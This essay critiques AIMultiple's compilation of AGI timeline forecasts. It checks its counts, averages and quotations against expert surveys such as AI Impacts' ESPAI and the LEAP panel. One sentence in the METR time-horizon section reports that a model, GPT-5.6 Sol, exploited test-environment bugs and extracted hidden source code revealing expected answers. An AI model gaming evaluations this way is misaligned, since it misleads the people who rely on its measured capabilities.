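# How reliable are AIMultiple's compilations of AGI forecasts, compared with expert surveys and forecasting platforms?

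## How AIMultiple's article is built and kept up to date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, rather than in one field such as chess or translation. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have predicted its arrival for decades, and their dates vary widely. Those in circulation in late 2026 range from within the year to after 2060. Someone who wants a single answer will often end up with a compilation, an article or dataset that gathers forecasts other people collected or made. One of the most quoted comes from AIMultiple, a technology research site, where the principal analyst Cem Dilmegani maintains an article first published in 2017. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites "a 2025 study that analyzed over 8,000 predictions", a description that fits AIMultiple's edition of May 2025. Calling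 it a study overstates what AIMultiple did, because it did not choose respondents, ask them set questions and publish their answers, as researchers do in a primary survey.

A 50% year is the year by which a person or group gives an event an even chance of having happened. When people report that a survey "predicts" 2047, they usually mean its 50% year. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone used in surveys by the research group AI Impacts, and it is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The singularity is a hypothetical period of very rapid, self-reinforcing growth in machine intelligence. It is a different event from AGI and might follow it quickly, slowly or never.

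AIMultiple's article blurs the distinction between AGI and the singularity. Dilmegani's November 2026 edition, *AGI/Singularity*, defines AGI as a system that "matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks", but also treats AGI as another name for the singularity. It introduces its chart as giving the year of the singularity, while its note on method refers to the year of AGI. In January 2024 a reader asked in the comments whether the two terms meant the same thing, and got no reply. The November list of AGI predictions gives 2045 as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date, but Dilmegani's May 2025 edition, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, reported that Kurzweil expects AGI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. The list therefore includes his singularity date as an AGI date, sixteen years later than his actual AGI forecast.

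### The publisher and its money

AIMultiple describes itself as independent and entirely employee-owned. Its founding team began writing for buyers of business technology in 2017 and set up the company in 2019. It reports about 300,000 visitors a month and about a thousand published articles, most of them on subjects far removed from AGI, such as coding tools, web scraping, cybersecurity and process automation. Dilmegani trained as a computer engineer, took an MBA at Columbia and worked as a consultant at McKinsey and Altman Solon. The co-author, Sıla Ermut, is an industry analyst with a master's degree in social psychology and a background in recruitment. Neither biography mentions work on forecasting. This may not matter, since compiling forecasts mostly takes careful reading, but it means the article's authority depends on its sources and on how faithfully Dilmegani and Ermut report them.

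AIMultiple discloses its sources of income in *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis*. AI labs and software vendors subscribe to have their products benchmarked, technology users pay for consulting, and investors pay for market data and due diligence. AIMultiple links the names of subscribers' products and puts those products at the top of lists for which no performance data exist. According to the company, subscribers cannot withdraw from a benchmark or influence its results, and it promises to tell readers whenever a page mentions a subscriber's product.

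These rules suit product comparisons. The AGI article compares no products, but it quotes the heads of several leading labs, and such labs are among the kinds of customer AIMultiple serves. There is no evidence that a subscription has ever changed a forecast date in the article. The article's commercial value more likely comes from the visitors it attracts, since subscribers pay partly for links shown to those visitors.

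AIMultiple's *Editorial policy* describes how its articles are produced. An industry analyst researches and drafts the article and is credited as "Researcher" (Ermut, in this case). A second analyst, who is not named in the byline, checks that it relies on the latest and most reliable sources. Dilmegani then reads and finalizes it, and is listed as the author. The policy requires a review at least once a year, and AIMultiple says it updates most of its research quarterly or monthly.

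### Three categories and a weighted average

The article centres on a chart of when people have expected AGI, plotted by the year of the forecast. The May 2025 edition had the chart but no explanation of how it was drawn. The November 2026 edition has a short section on method, and the changelog records the addition.

Dilmegani and Ermut sort forecasts into three categories. The "scientific" category holds survey results, which they take from ten peer-reviewed papers. The "individual" category holds the forecasts of 18 AI experts, a label that stretches to company heads and investors. The third category, "prediction markets", covers Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus, although people on Metaculus submit forecasts and do not trade. For each category and each year, the authors then plot a weighted average. If the forecasts in one category and year give the dates y₁, y₂ and so on, with weights w₁,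 w₂ and so on, the plotted point is

(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …).

They do not state the weights. The number of participants is the natural guess, and the entries for August 2026 show what it would produce. Four of the platform questions come with both a date and a number of participants:

- 2028, from 1,800 people on Metaculus (a "weakly general" AI system)
- 2029, from 180 people on Metaculus (a long, adversarial Turing test)
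- 2033, from 1,900 people on Metaculus (the first general AI system)
- 2034, from about 1,100 people on Manifold (a high-quality, adversarial Turing test)

These average 2031 whether or not they are weighted by participants, so the missing weights make little difference here. The questions differ a good deal, which the average doesn't show.

### Where the headline date comes from

With each edition, the count in the article's title has grown and the answer at the top has changed. AIMultiple's 2024 edition, *When will singularity happen?*, drew on five surveys and gave a very cautious date.

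| Edition | Predictions in the title | Answer at the top | Summary of the surveys further down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 1,700 | Before the end of the century | Most participants expected it before 2060 |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040 (surveys); around 2030 (entrepreneurs) | 50% year between 2040 and 2061 |
| November 2026 | 10,000 | Late 2020s to early 2030s | 50% year between 2047 and 2061 |

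(In February 2026 the count stood at 9,800.)

From top to bottom, the third column appears to show expert timelines shrinking from most of a century to a few years, while the fourth column barely changes. The lower end of the fourth column moves later because of a correction. In May 2025, Dilmegani gave 2040 as the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and that edition's answer for surveys was "around 2040". The November edition gives 2047 for the same survey.

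So the November headline cannot come from the surveys, because none of the survey results in the article has a 50% year before 2040. The newest, from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is 2050. The early dates come from the other two categories. Of the 14 entrepreneurs and researchers whom Dilmegani and Ermut list by name, nine put AGI in 2030 or earlier, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. The platform questions have dates in the early 2030s. Together, these two categories give almost exactly the headline's "late 2020s to early 2030s".

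Dilmegani and Ermut present the headline date as the answer from 10,000 predictions, although more than 6,000 of these come from surveys that point to the middle of the century. A headline of this kind is defensible, because many of the surveys are old, AI has moved fast since, and a reader in late 2026 may reasonably care more about forecasts from 2026 than about one from 2009, but they do not make that argument. The May 2025 edition handled this better by giving separate, labelled dates for the surveys and the entrepreneurs. In the later edition, readers have to get some way down the page to discover that the largest group of forecasts differs from the date in the first line.

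The article's conclusion has hardly changed. The 2025 and 2026 editions, eighteen months apart, both end with the suggestion that AGI could emerge "as early as 2026–2035" and the same remark about entrepreneurs.

### Two tests of the updating

The 2026 edition adds new figures from forecasting platforms, a new expert survey, and an October 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened an earlier estimate. Two other passages look current but are out of date.

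The first concerns how long a task AI can handle. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2025 Dilmegani wrote that "newer models, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1" could complete tasks that take a person nearly an hour. In November 2026 the sentence names Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 instead, but is otherwise the same, including the figure of nearly an hour.

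AIMultiple should have caught the problem from the sentence just before it, which says that the horizon doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, one hour would grow to nearly six in eighteen months. METR puts GPT-5, a model from 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, the estimate depends on how cheating is scored. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gives 11.3 hours and counting them as successes gives more than 270, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure deserves little weight, but even the lower one is more than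 eleven times AIMultiple's. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", which is another reason not to apply an old number to a new model.

The second passage is about a forecast by Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Dilmegani and Ermut write that eight of the team's forecasters updated its AGI predictions in January 2026, giving a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. Samotsvety published the same figures, also from eight forecasters, after a meeting on 21 January 2023, three years before the date AIMultiple gives.

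The wrong date changes what the numbers mean. In January 2023, a 10% chance by 2026 covered three to four years. Dated January 2026 and worded by AIMultiple as "in 2026", it becomes a 10% chance within the next twelve months, a much stronger claim that the team never made. The 2041 figure now appears to come from forecasters who have seen the models of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The May 2025 edition had no Samotsvety entry, so somebody later added an old forecast as a new one. The error probably affects only the text, since the method section does not list Samotsvety among the chart's sources.

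Neither mistake supports the headline's early date for AGI. One understates current AI's abilities, and the other presents an old, mid-range forecast as recent. The mistakes suggest haste more than bias. They also suggest that the three readers described in the editorial policy were not opening the links, because in both cases the source contradicts the article's sentence.

### Signs of writing for search engines

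Several features suggest that AIMultiple writes and updates the article partly with search rankings in mind. The titles start with a count that has risen over time. The 2024 edition had the year in its title and a passage addressed to "those who came to get quick answers". According to the citation box in the 2026 edition, pasting the version with a link "preserves the backlink"; search engines use backlinks, which are links from other sites, to rank pages. Readers can also click a button to make AIMultiple a "preferred source" on Google, so that it appears more often in their results. The changelog reports 32 updates, but an entry such as "Updated the number of analyzed predictions in the introduction" does not give the old number or the reason for the change.

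This motive is inferred from these features, and AIMultiple has not stated it. Each feature also has an innocent use. Readers like a quick answer, scholars like a ready-made citation, and a changelog is good practice. But a publisher that gains from looking up to date has more reason to replace model names than to recheck the figures beside them.

Unlike many compilations, the article also links to its sources, warns about bias and recalls failed forecasts. The links, about sixty in all, let an outsider spot the problem with the Samotsvety date in a minute or two. Dilmegani and Ermut warn that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than researchers and "benefit from increased interest in AI". The failed forecasts they cite include Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that radiologists would soon be unnecessary.

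Dilmegani has also accepted corrections in public. In November 2021 a reader pointed out that the MIT professor Patrick Winston had been half joking when he gave a date twenty years away, which he offered only as if "with a knife at my throat". Dilmegani replied the same day that "we should have read the source more carefully" and reworded the entry to caution that the date is hard to estimate, but the list still includes Winston, at 2040.

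Readers can also download the summary data behind the charts and tables for free, in four files containing 274 data points. Only paying members can access the more detailed data.

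## What goes wrong when the predictions are counted, averaged and quoted

### Counting people and predictions

Figures on the page add up to the 8,590 predictions in the title of Dilmegani's May 2025 edition: 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 Metaculus participants and 12 named individuals. The Metaculus figure is the sum of the participants in four separate questions (172 + 81 + 1,563 + 1,474). The same user can answer all four, so the 3,290 could be as few as 1,563 people. The total would be fine as a count of predictions, since one person can make several, but Dilmegani also describes the 8,590 as AI researchers, scientists and participants in prediction markets, which makes it a count of people.

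The survey total also has problems. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Dilmegani reports that 550 participants answered it, but Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people and received 170 responses, and they counted anyone who belonged to two of the groups twice. The mistake is easy to make because they call the people they invited "participants" a page before they give the response rate. It dates back to at least AIMultiple's 2024 edition, whose total of about 1,700 includes the 550 (738 + 550 + 352 + 32 + 21 = 1,693).

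Dilmegani also seems to have counted one survey twice. By the page's own figures, the surveys that give a date for AGI had 4,932 participants, 356 fewer than AIMultiple's total of 5,288. AI Impacts' 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all already included in that total, and 356 of them fully answered the question about human-level AI. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), which AIMultiple's article cites for a different survey, charted the answers of those 356. Using that chart would also explain why AIMultiple's range for the surveys ended at 2061, which is the median answer of the 356 but matches none of the surveys on its page. AIMultiple has not shown how it reached its total, so this is an inference, but it would be odd for both numbers to match by chance.

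AIMultiple's total of 5,288 includes many people who never answered the question behind their survey's date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey that appeared in a journal in October 2025, gives the number of participants as 2,778. Only 1,714 of them answered the question behind the survey's 2047 date, because the researchers gave each person only some of the questions. Counting only the responses behind each survey's date reduces AIMultiple's total to about 3,100 at most.

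For the November 2026 edition, Dilmegani raised the total to more than 6,000 "AI researchers and experts", again without showing the calculation. Adding all 858 respondents in the latest wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to the old total of 5,288 gives 6,146, but 601 of those respondents were members of the public. Adding only the panel's 205 experts gives 5,493. Dilmegani may have reached the new total some other way.

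None of this changes the dates much, because the only survey in a given year sets that year's point on the chart whatever its weight. But the inflated count, which AIMultiple puts in the title, makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Averaging answers to different questions

The surveys on AIMultiple's line for scientists asked about different things, although joining them in a line suggests repeated measurements of the same thing. AI Impacts began its series in 2016 with the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to researchers who had published at two of the main machine-learning conferences.

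| Survey | When asked | Responses | What had to happen | 50% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 352 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 | AI systems together can do 99% of paid tasks at least as well as a typical human | 2068 |
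| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 | Machines together can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 (1,714 on this question) | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical worker. Such a machine could still fail at a great many tasks, and they later conceded that it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most". AI Impacts later used the same term for a much harder milestone.

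Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about several thresholds in the same questionnaire, which isolates the effect of the threshold. The median respondent gave an even chance of AI doing 50% of paid tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Counted from 2018, these are 2028, 2043 and 2068. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore added 25 years to the median forecast.

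AIMultiple uses only the 99% answer. It probably took this choice from Our World in Data, which used the 99% answer in its own chart as the one most comparable to the other studies shown. That was reasonable for Our World in Data's chart, since one of the other studies was AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which asked about every task. It makes less sense for AIMultiple's chart, which also includes Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked about "most human professions".

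In May 2026 a reader named Ellis asked in the comments under Dilmegani's article why the scientists' expected date moved from 2045 in 2012 to 2068 in 2018. Ermut replied in September that researchers had probably become more cautious because they had seen several more years of progress on narrow tasks that had not turned into general intelligence.

This is a plausible story, but the change of question could account for the entire move. The chart's line rises by 23 years, and the step from 90% to 99% is worth 25. If AIMultiple had used the 90% answer, the 2018 point would be at 2043 and the line would have gone down slightly. (The 2045 is a little odd too. Müller and Bostrom report an overall median of 2040, and a range of 2040–2050 in their abstract. AIMultiple seems to have taken the middle of the range.)

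The mix of respondents also changed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 of the 170 responses came from people at two conferences on AGI, whom they describe as committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence. That group's median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. In 2018, only 45 of the 164 complete responses came from the comparable event, a joint conference on human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these attendees gave earlier dates, and their regression implies that, other things equal, they expected the 99% milestone in a little over half as many years as the other respondents did. With a smaller share of such people in the sample, the 2018 date would be later even if nobody had changed their mind.

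Some evidence supports Ermut's explanation. AI Impacts noted that when it used the question format of older surveys in 2016, the result was 2057, later than the 2035 to 2050 found in those surveys. The best test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019 put the same question to people who had answered the 2016 survey. For the 49 people whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. This shift fits Ermut's explanation, but with so few people it is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues' main sample gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when analysed in the same way. The 2019 question set a lower bar, which would be expected to produce an earlier date, so this result also hints at growing caution.

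However, AI Impacts asked the same question in 2016 and 2022 and got 2061 and then 2060. I think researchers grew only a little more cautious in the late 2010s, if at all, and any shift in their forecasts was much smaller than 23 years.

An average also cannot include people who answer "never". Müller and Bostrom left them out of their figures, which removed 4% of answers at the 50% level and 16.5% at the 90% level. In a 2019 poll of 32 experts that AIMultiple cites, 21% said never. The result also depends on the type of average. Müller and Bostrom's median for the 50% year is 2040, but their mean is 2081, because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so late answers could raise the mean far more than early ones could lower it.

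### How 2047 became 2040

Forecasts can change when people quote them, as happened with AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the May 2025 edition, Dilmegani wrote that HLMI "is estimated to occur until 2040". "Until" presumably means "by", since the same page uses it that way for other surveys. Dilmegani's version gave a date seven years too early and left out the 50% probability.

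Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, which covered Dilmegani's February 2025 update, went further, saying the 2023 survey suggested that AGI would arrive "by 2040 at the latest". The survey's respondents had given even odds that machines would still fall short in 2047.

Live Science also reported that the new analysis cut 20 years from earlier predictions. With the correct figure, the cut is 13 years, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047. Live Science then gave a 50% probability that human-level AI would arrive between 2040 and 2061. AIMultiple's sentence can be read that way, but in most of the surveys, the year by which the probability reached 50% ranged from 2040 to 2061. This doesn't mean that the probability of arrival within that period is 50%.

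Dilmegani's later correction restored both the 50% and the 2047, but Live Science's article still has 2040. AIMultiple also made another mistake in its 2024 edition, reporting that 10% of Müller and Bostrom's participants thought AGI likely by 2022 and 90% thought so by 2075. In fact, the percentages are probabilities. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of AGI by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. Later editions corrected this.

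The 2023 survey appears a second time on the November page, under another name. Dilmegani and Ermut describe a report "by MIT" that gives a 50% chance of several milestones by 2028 and a date of around 2047 for machines to surpass people at all economically valuable tasks. MIT Technology Review Insights, the custom publishing division of the magazine MIT Technology Review, published the report, *The road to artificial general intelligence*, and the chip designer Arm sponsored it. Its 2047 figure comes from "one expert survey", with a link to AI Impacts' paper on the 2023 survey.

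The 2028 figure matches the same paper, but its meaning changed twice as it was requoted. AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do certain tasks by 2028, such as building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model. MIT Technology Review Insights called these tasks "AGI milestones". AIMultiple then gave knowledge transfer and broad reasoning as examples of the milestones, but neither is among the survey's 39 tasks. Readers who see 2047 twice on one page, attributed once to AI Impacts and once to "MIT", will probably conclude that two groups of researchers agree.

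### Who gets onto the list

The 12 individuals made about one in 700 of the predictions in the May 2025 count, but individuals are one of the chart's three categories, so the choice of people matters a good deal. Dilmegani and Ermut describe the 14 people on the current list as among the most prominent entrepreneurs and researchers, and give no other criterion. In practice, a person must also have named a date. The article mentions elsewhere that the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton doubt that larger language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but neither is on the list.

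AIMultiple's 2024 edition listed four people, with AGI dates from 2030 to 2050, and all four are still listed with the same dates. Of the ten people added since, eight expect AGI by 2030 or earlier, and all eight have founded, led or financed technology companies. The later dates on the list are therefore mostly older than the early ones. Some of the shift toward earlier dates comes from people changing their forecasts, as Hassabis did when he went from 2035 to 2028–29 between the last two editions. But part of it comes from adding people who already had early dates.

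The later dates are also weaker than they look. Winston's 2040 began as a reluctant estimate of "20 years", and the entry is still undated, although it is at least five years old. Kurzweil's 2045 is a date for the singularity, not AGI. Dilmegani's May 2025 list marked 2045 as an earlier forecast and gave 2032 as the one from 2024, but the November list dropped 2032.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's entry, a 50% chance by 2040, has no date either. According to Our World in Data, Cotra published an estimate in 2020 of 2050 and shortened it by ten years in 2022, so the 2040 estimate is four years old. It also refers to "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra reached the 2020 estimate by working out how much computation it might take to train such a system and when that much would become affordable. AIMultiple's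 list does not show that this entry rests on a model, while most of the others come from interviews and talks.

### What a compilation can show

A compilation can still be useful without producing a good forecast, because it can show how widely opinions differ to someone who has heard only Musk's date or only one survey's. Parts of AIMultiple's article do this well. Dilmegani's paragraphs on the 2018 and 2019 surveys state the 99% and 90% thresholds, so the information Ellis needed was on the page, some way below the chart.

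The defence holds when a compilation gives the definition, year and source of each date. Our World in Data drew every expert's answer as a separate line, printed the wording of each survey's question and warned that the definitions differ a lot. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses the weaknesses of each group of forecasters separately and, like Our World in Data, doesn't try to combine the forecasts into one date.

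AIMultiple's range of "2047 to 2061" could also mislead readers into thinking that experts largely agree. It covers the central results of most of the surveys in the compilation, and these are much closer together than individual respondents' answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the standard deviation of the answers for the 50% year was 153 years.

This defence does not apply to the weighted average. Averaging improves an estimate when people guess the same quantity independently, because some of their errors cancel out. AIMultiple averages guesses about different milestones, and some of those guesses come from the same people. There is no reason to expect differences in definition to cancel out.

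## What designed surveys measure, and how far to trust them

Researchers who run their own survey can give every respondent the same definition of human-level AI and decide in advance whom to ask. The most quoted date from such a survey, 2047 for HLMI, comes from the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts had also run in 2016 and 2022 with nearly identical questions.

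### From 2,778 people to one date

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. Of the 18,459 people they could reach, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. They promised each respondent $50 because, in a pilot, the paid group had responded much more often than the unpaid group.

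A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but it would distort the result if respondents held unusual views. To reduce that risk, the invitation described the topic only vaguely. Katja Grace, who led the survey, reports in *FAQ* (2025) that the team also looked up details of many people who did not respond. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average, and those who did expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Highly cited authors also responded less often, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI dates. The sample therefore seems reasonably representative of people who publish AI research, few of whom have any training in forecasting.

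The team then divided respondents at random in two ways. One division set the milestone. Some people got the question about HLMI, which produced 1,714 usable answers. Others got one about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which produced 774. The other division set the form of the question. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50. (The 40 was a slip in an early wave, which the team kept so that the waves would stay comparable.)

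Either way, each person supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to the three points, which is a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100% and whose shape depends on two numbers. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first person's curve gives for the milestone by year t, and so on for n people, the survey's forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

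and its 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%. Their average is 50%, although only one of them believes that. Averaging probabilities instead of years also lets the team include people who answered "never", whom Müller and Bostrom left out. The team entered 100 million years for these people, so they add almost nothing to the average in any year that matters.

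This calculation produced the 2047 date for HLMI. For FAOL, it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 2022 wave had put the 50% year at 2164.

Grace led another wave of the survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts lists no results from it on its blog. The 2047 date is therefore still based on answers from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

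### What the wording does

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is strange. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in all three waves and do not know the reason. They point out that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking of the hardest cases could easily make people more cautious.

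Some respondents may also have thought that FAOL required businesses to adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only what was feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contains the same misreading, describing FAOL as a milestone that requires economic deployment.

Some evidence favours the earlier date. The team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, each projection covers only one area and ignores any acceleration.

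The form of the question matters too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from the 2023 wave before any curve fitting:

| Milestone | Time until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a set time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

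Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 20, which means 2043. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years typically said 50%, which puts the same milestone at 2063. The survey assigned the two questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and the 20-year difference comes from how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues gave both versions equal weight to reach their combined estimate of 2047. They don't know which version is more accurate, so a different weighting would have been as easy to defend and would have produced a different date.

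Comparisons between waves are more reliable because the wording stayed the same. After curve fitting, even the question form that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022. The drop is also statistically significant among people who named years. Whatever the correct number of years is, AI researchers became more optimistic about the speed of progress between the two waves. Their forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by only one year on average.

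### Another analysis of the same answers

Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts published in December 2024, tests how much the dates depend on the method of calculation. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when Adamczewski replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the overall forecast hardly changed.

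Two other choices made much more difference. Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers with equal weight. Adamczewski then used the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which reduces the influence of extreme answers.

| Calculation | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
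| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL date differs slightly from the published 2116 because Adamczewski recalculated it.)

The 2073 date isn't clearly a better estimate than 2047. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in the switch to the median. The pooled date is a compromise between two groups who gave very different answers. Still, the two dates show that reasonable analysts can move the 50% year by 26 years using the same survey answers. Adamczewski recommends reporting the 20% and 80% years, 2048 and 2103, and showing how much people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

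Part of the case for pooling is that readers who are offered two dates tend to repeat the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the survey, from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is small, and there are reasons to prefer the HLMI date, since more people answered that question and its definition is closer to AGI. But the survey's abstract gives both dates, so anyone who read it saw the FAOL date of 2116.

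Academic work therefore contains selective reporting and errors, as compilations do. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also gives only the HLMI date. It gives the 2022 result as 2050, then reports a 13-year shift to 2047, which would require a starting date of 2060. AIMultiple's 2040 is the same sort of error.

### LEAP's AGI question

More recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned repeatedly since 2025. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

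The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes a harder test, beating "top human performance" on most such tasks.)

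Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming it happens. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date that AIMultiple lists is therefore conditional on the panel agreeing this century. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't, and the institute's own heading also omits this condition. With that chance included, the probability by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the unconditional 50% year is about 2057.

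This figure is approximate because the calculation assumes that probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. It also combines medians from separate questions, and the person in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on the other. An exact figure would require working out each expert's unconditional year and then taking the median.

Even so, 2057 is surprisingly late next to ESPAI's 2047. LEAP's milestone looks easier to reach, since it leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost, and its experts had seen two and a half more years of progress. The different mix of experts may explain part of the gap. The LEAP question also has no instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, and it asks when a majority of the panel will accept that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

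The institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally misreported the answers to a question about the panel's future opinions. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how easy the difference is to miss.

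Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The best answer to the survey's question is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would imply that the panelist believes the chance is only about 4%. Nobody can make this conversion for the real panel, because nobody knows what each person assumed or even which question they thought they were answering. One superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake.

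The institute corrected the report after titotal and Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem, which Bouchard had noticed first. The text now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. The institute defended the design by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while a vote of the panel can be counted and used to score the forecasts. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, though titotal suggests asking for the plain probability as well. The error affected only one of the report's 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so it was among those people were most likely to quote.

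### Opinion and accuracy

A survey could measure researchers' opinions perfectly and still give a bad forecast. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents have no special skill in forecasting, and they count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the averages. Comparing old answers with what happened is a better test of accuracy.

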